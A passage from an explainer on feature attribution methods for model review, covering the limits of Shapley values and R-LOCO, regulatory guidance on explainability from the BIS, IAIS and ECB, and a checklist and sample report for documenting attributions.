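| With squares and square roots | 86% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
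| With products of two features | 67% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

The 41% for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the formulas above, which imply that the top two features by exact Shapley value should include about 80% of those in use. The table therefore probably overstates how badly Shapley values do, but the worked example still shows that they can credit the wrong feature.

R-LOCO's clusters can't separate the two regions of the model $f = x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ otherwise, because squared errors rise equally in both. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to fix this. Like other tests that retrain a model, R-LOCO also may not show which inputs the reviewed model uses, and it gives no importance to either of two identical features.

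### What a report has to state

Official guidance sometimes names local attribution methods. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The guidance suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider simpler models. The summary mentions no baseline, sample size or interval. The paper also finds that many guidelines on managing the risks of financial models do not explicitly mention explainability.

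The European Central Bank revised its guide to banks' internal models in July 2025. A new section is meant to ensure that models using machine learning are adequately explainable, according to law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025).

Sarpong and Commey offer more detail in a ten-item checklist for local attributions, which they present as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. The first seven items are the model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, how the method simulates a feature's absence, the sampling or integration procedure, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the size of its approximation error. The last three are a sanity check (such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised), a test of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that might apply.

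Global measures need further entries for the review sample and the variation within it. A report on the running example could be this short:

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The score before the threshold of 5, not the flag |
| Method | Exact Shapley values, averaged without their signs |
| Baseline | Zero contribution from absent components |
| Sample | 1,000 independent routine applications, drawn at random |
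| Firing threshold | Any non-zero contribution; frequencies of 100%, 10% and 1% for A, B and C |
| Normalisation | Shares of the sum: 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%, from a raw total of 0.9 |
| Interval | 95% bootstrap over applications: 0.5 for A, 0.25 to 0.36 for B, 0.04 to 0.17 for C |
| Subgroup values | On the ten flagged inputs: 0.5 for A, 0 for B, 10 for C |
| Ablation check | Removing A or B changes no flags; removing C removes all ten |

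A reviewer who also keeps the attribution matrix, with an identifier for each input, can later compute the scores for a subgroup that nobody had considered.
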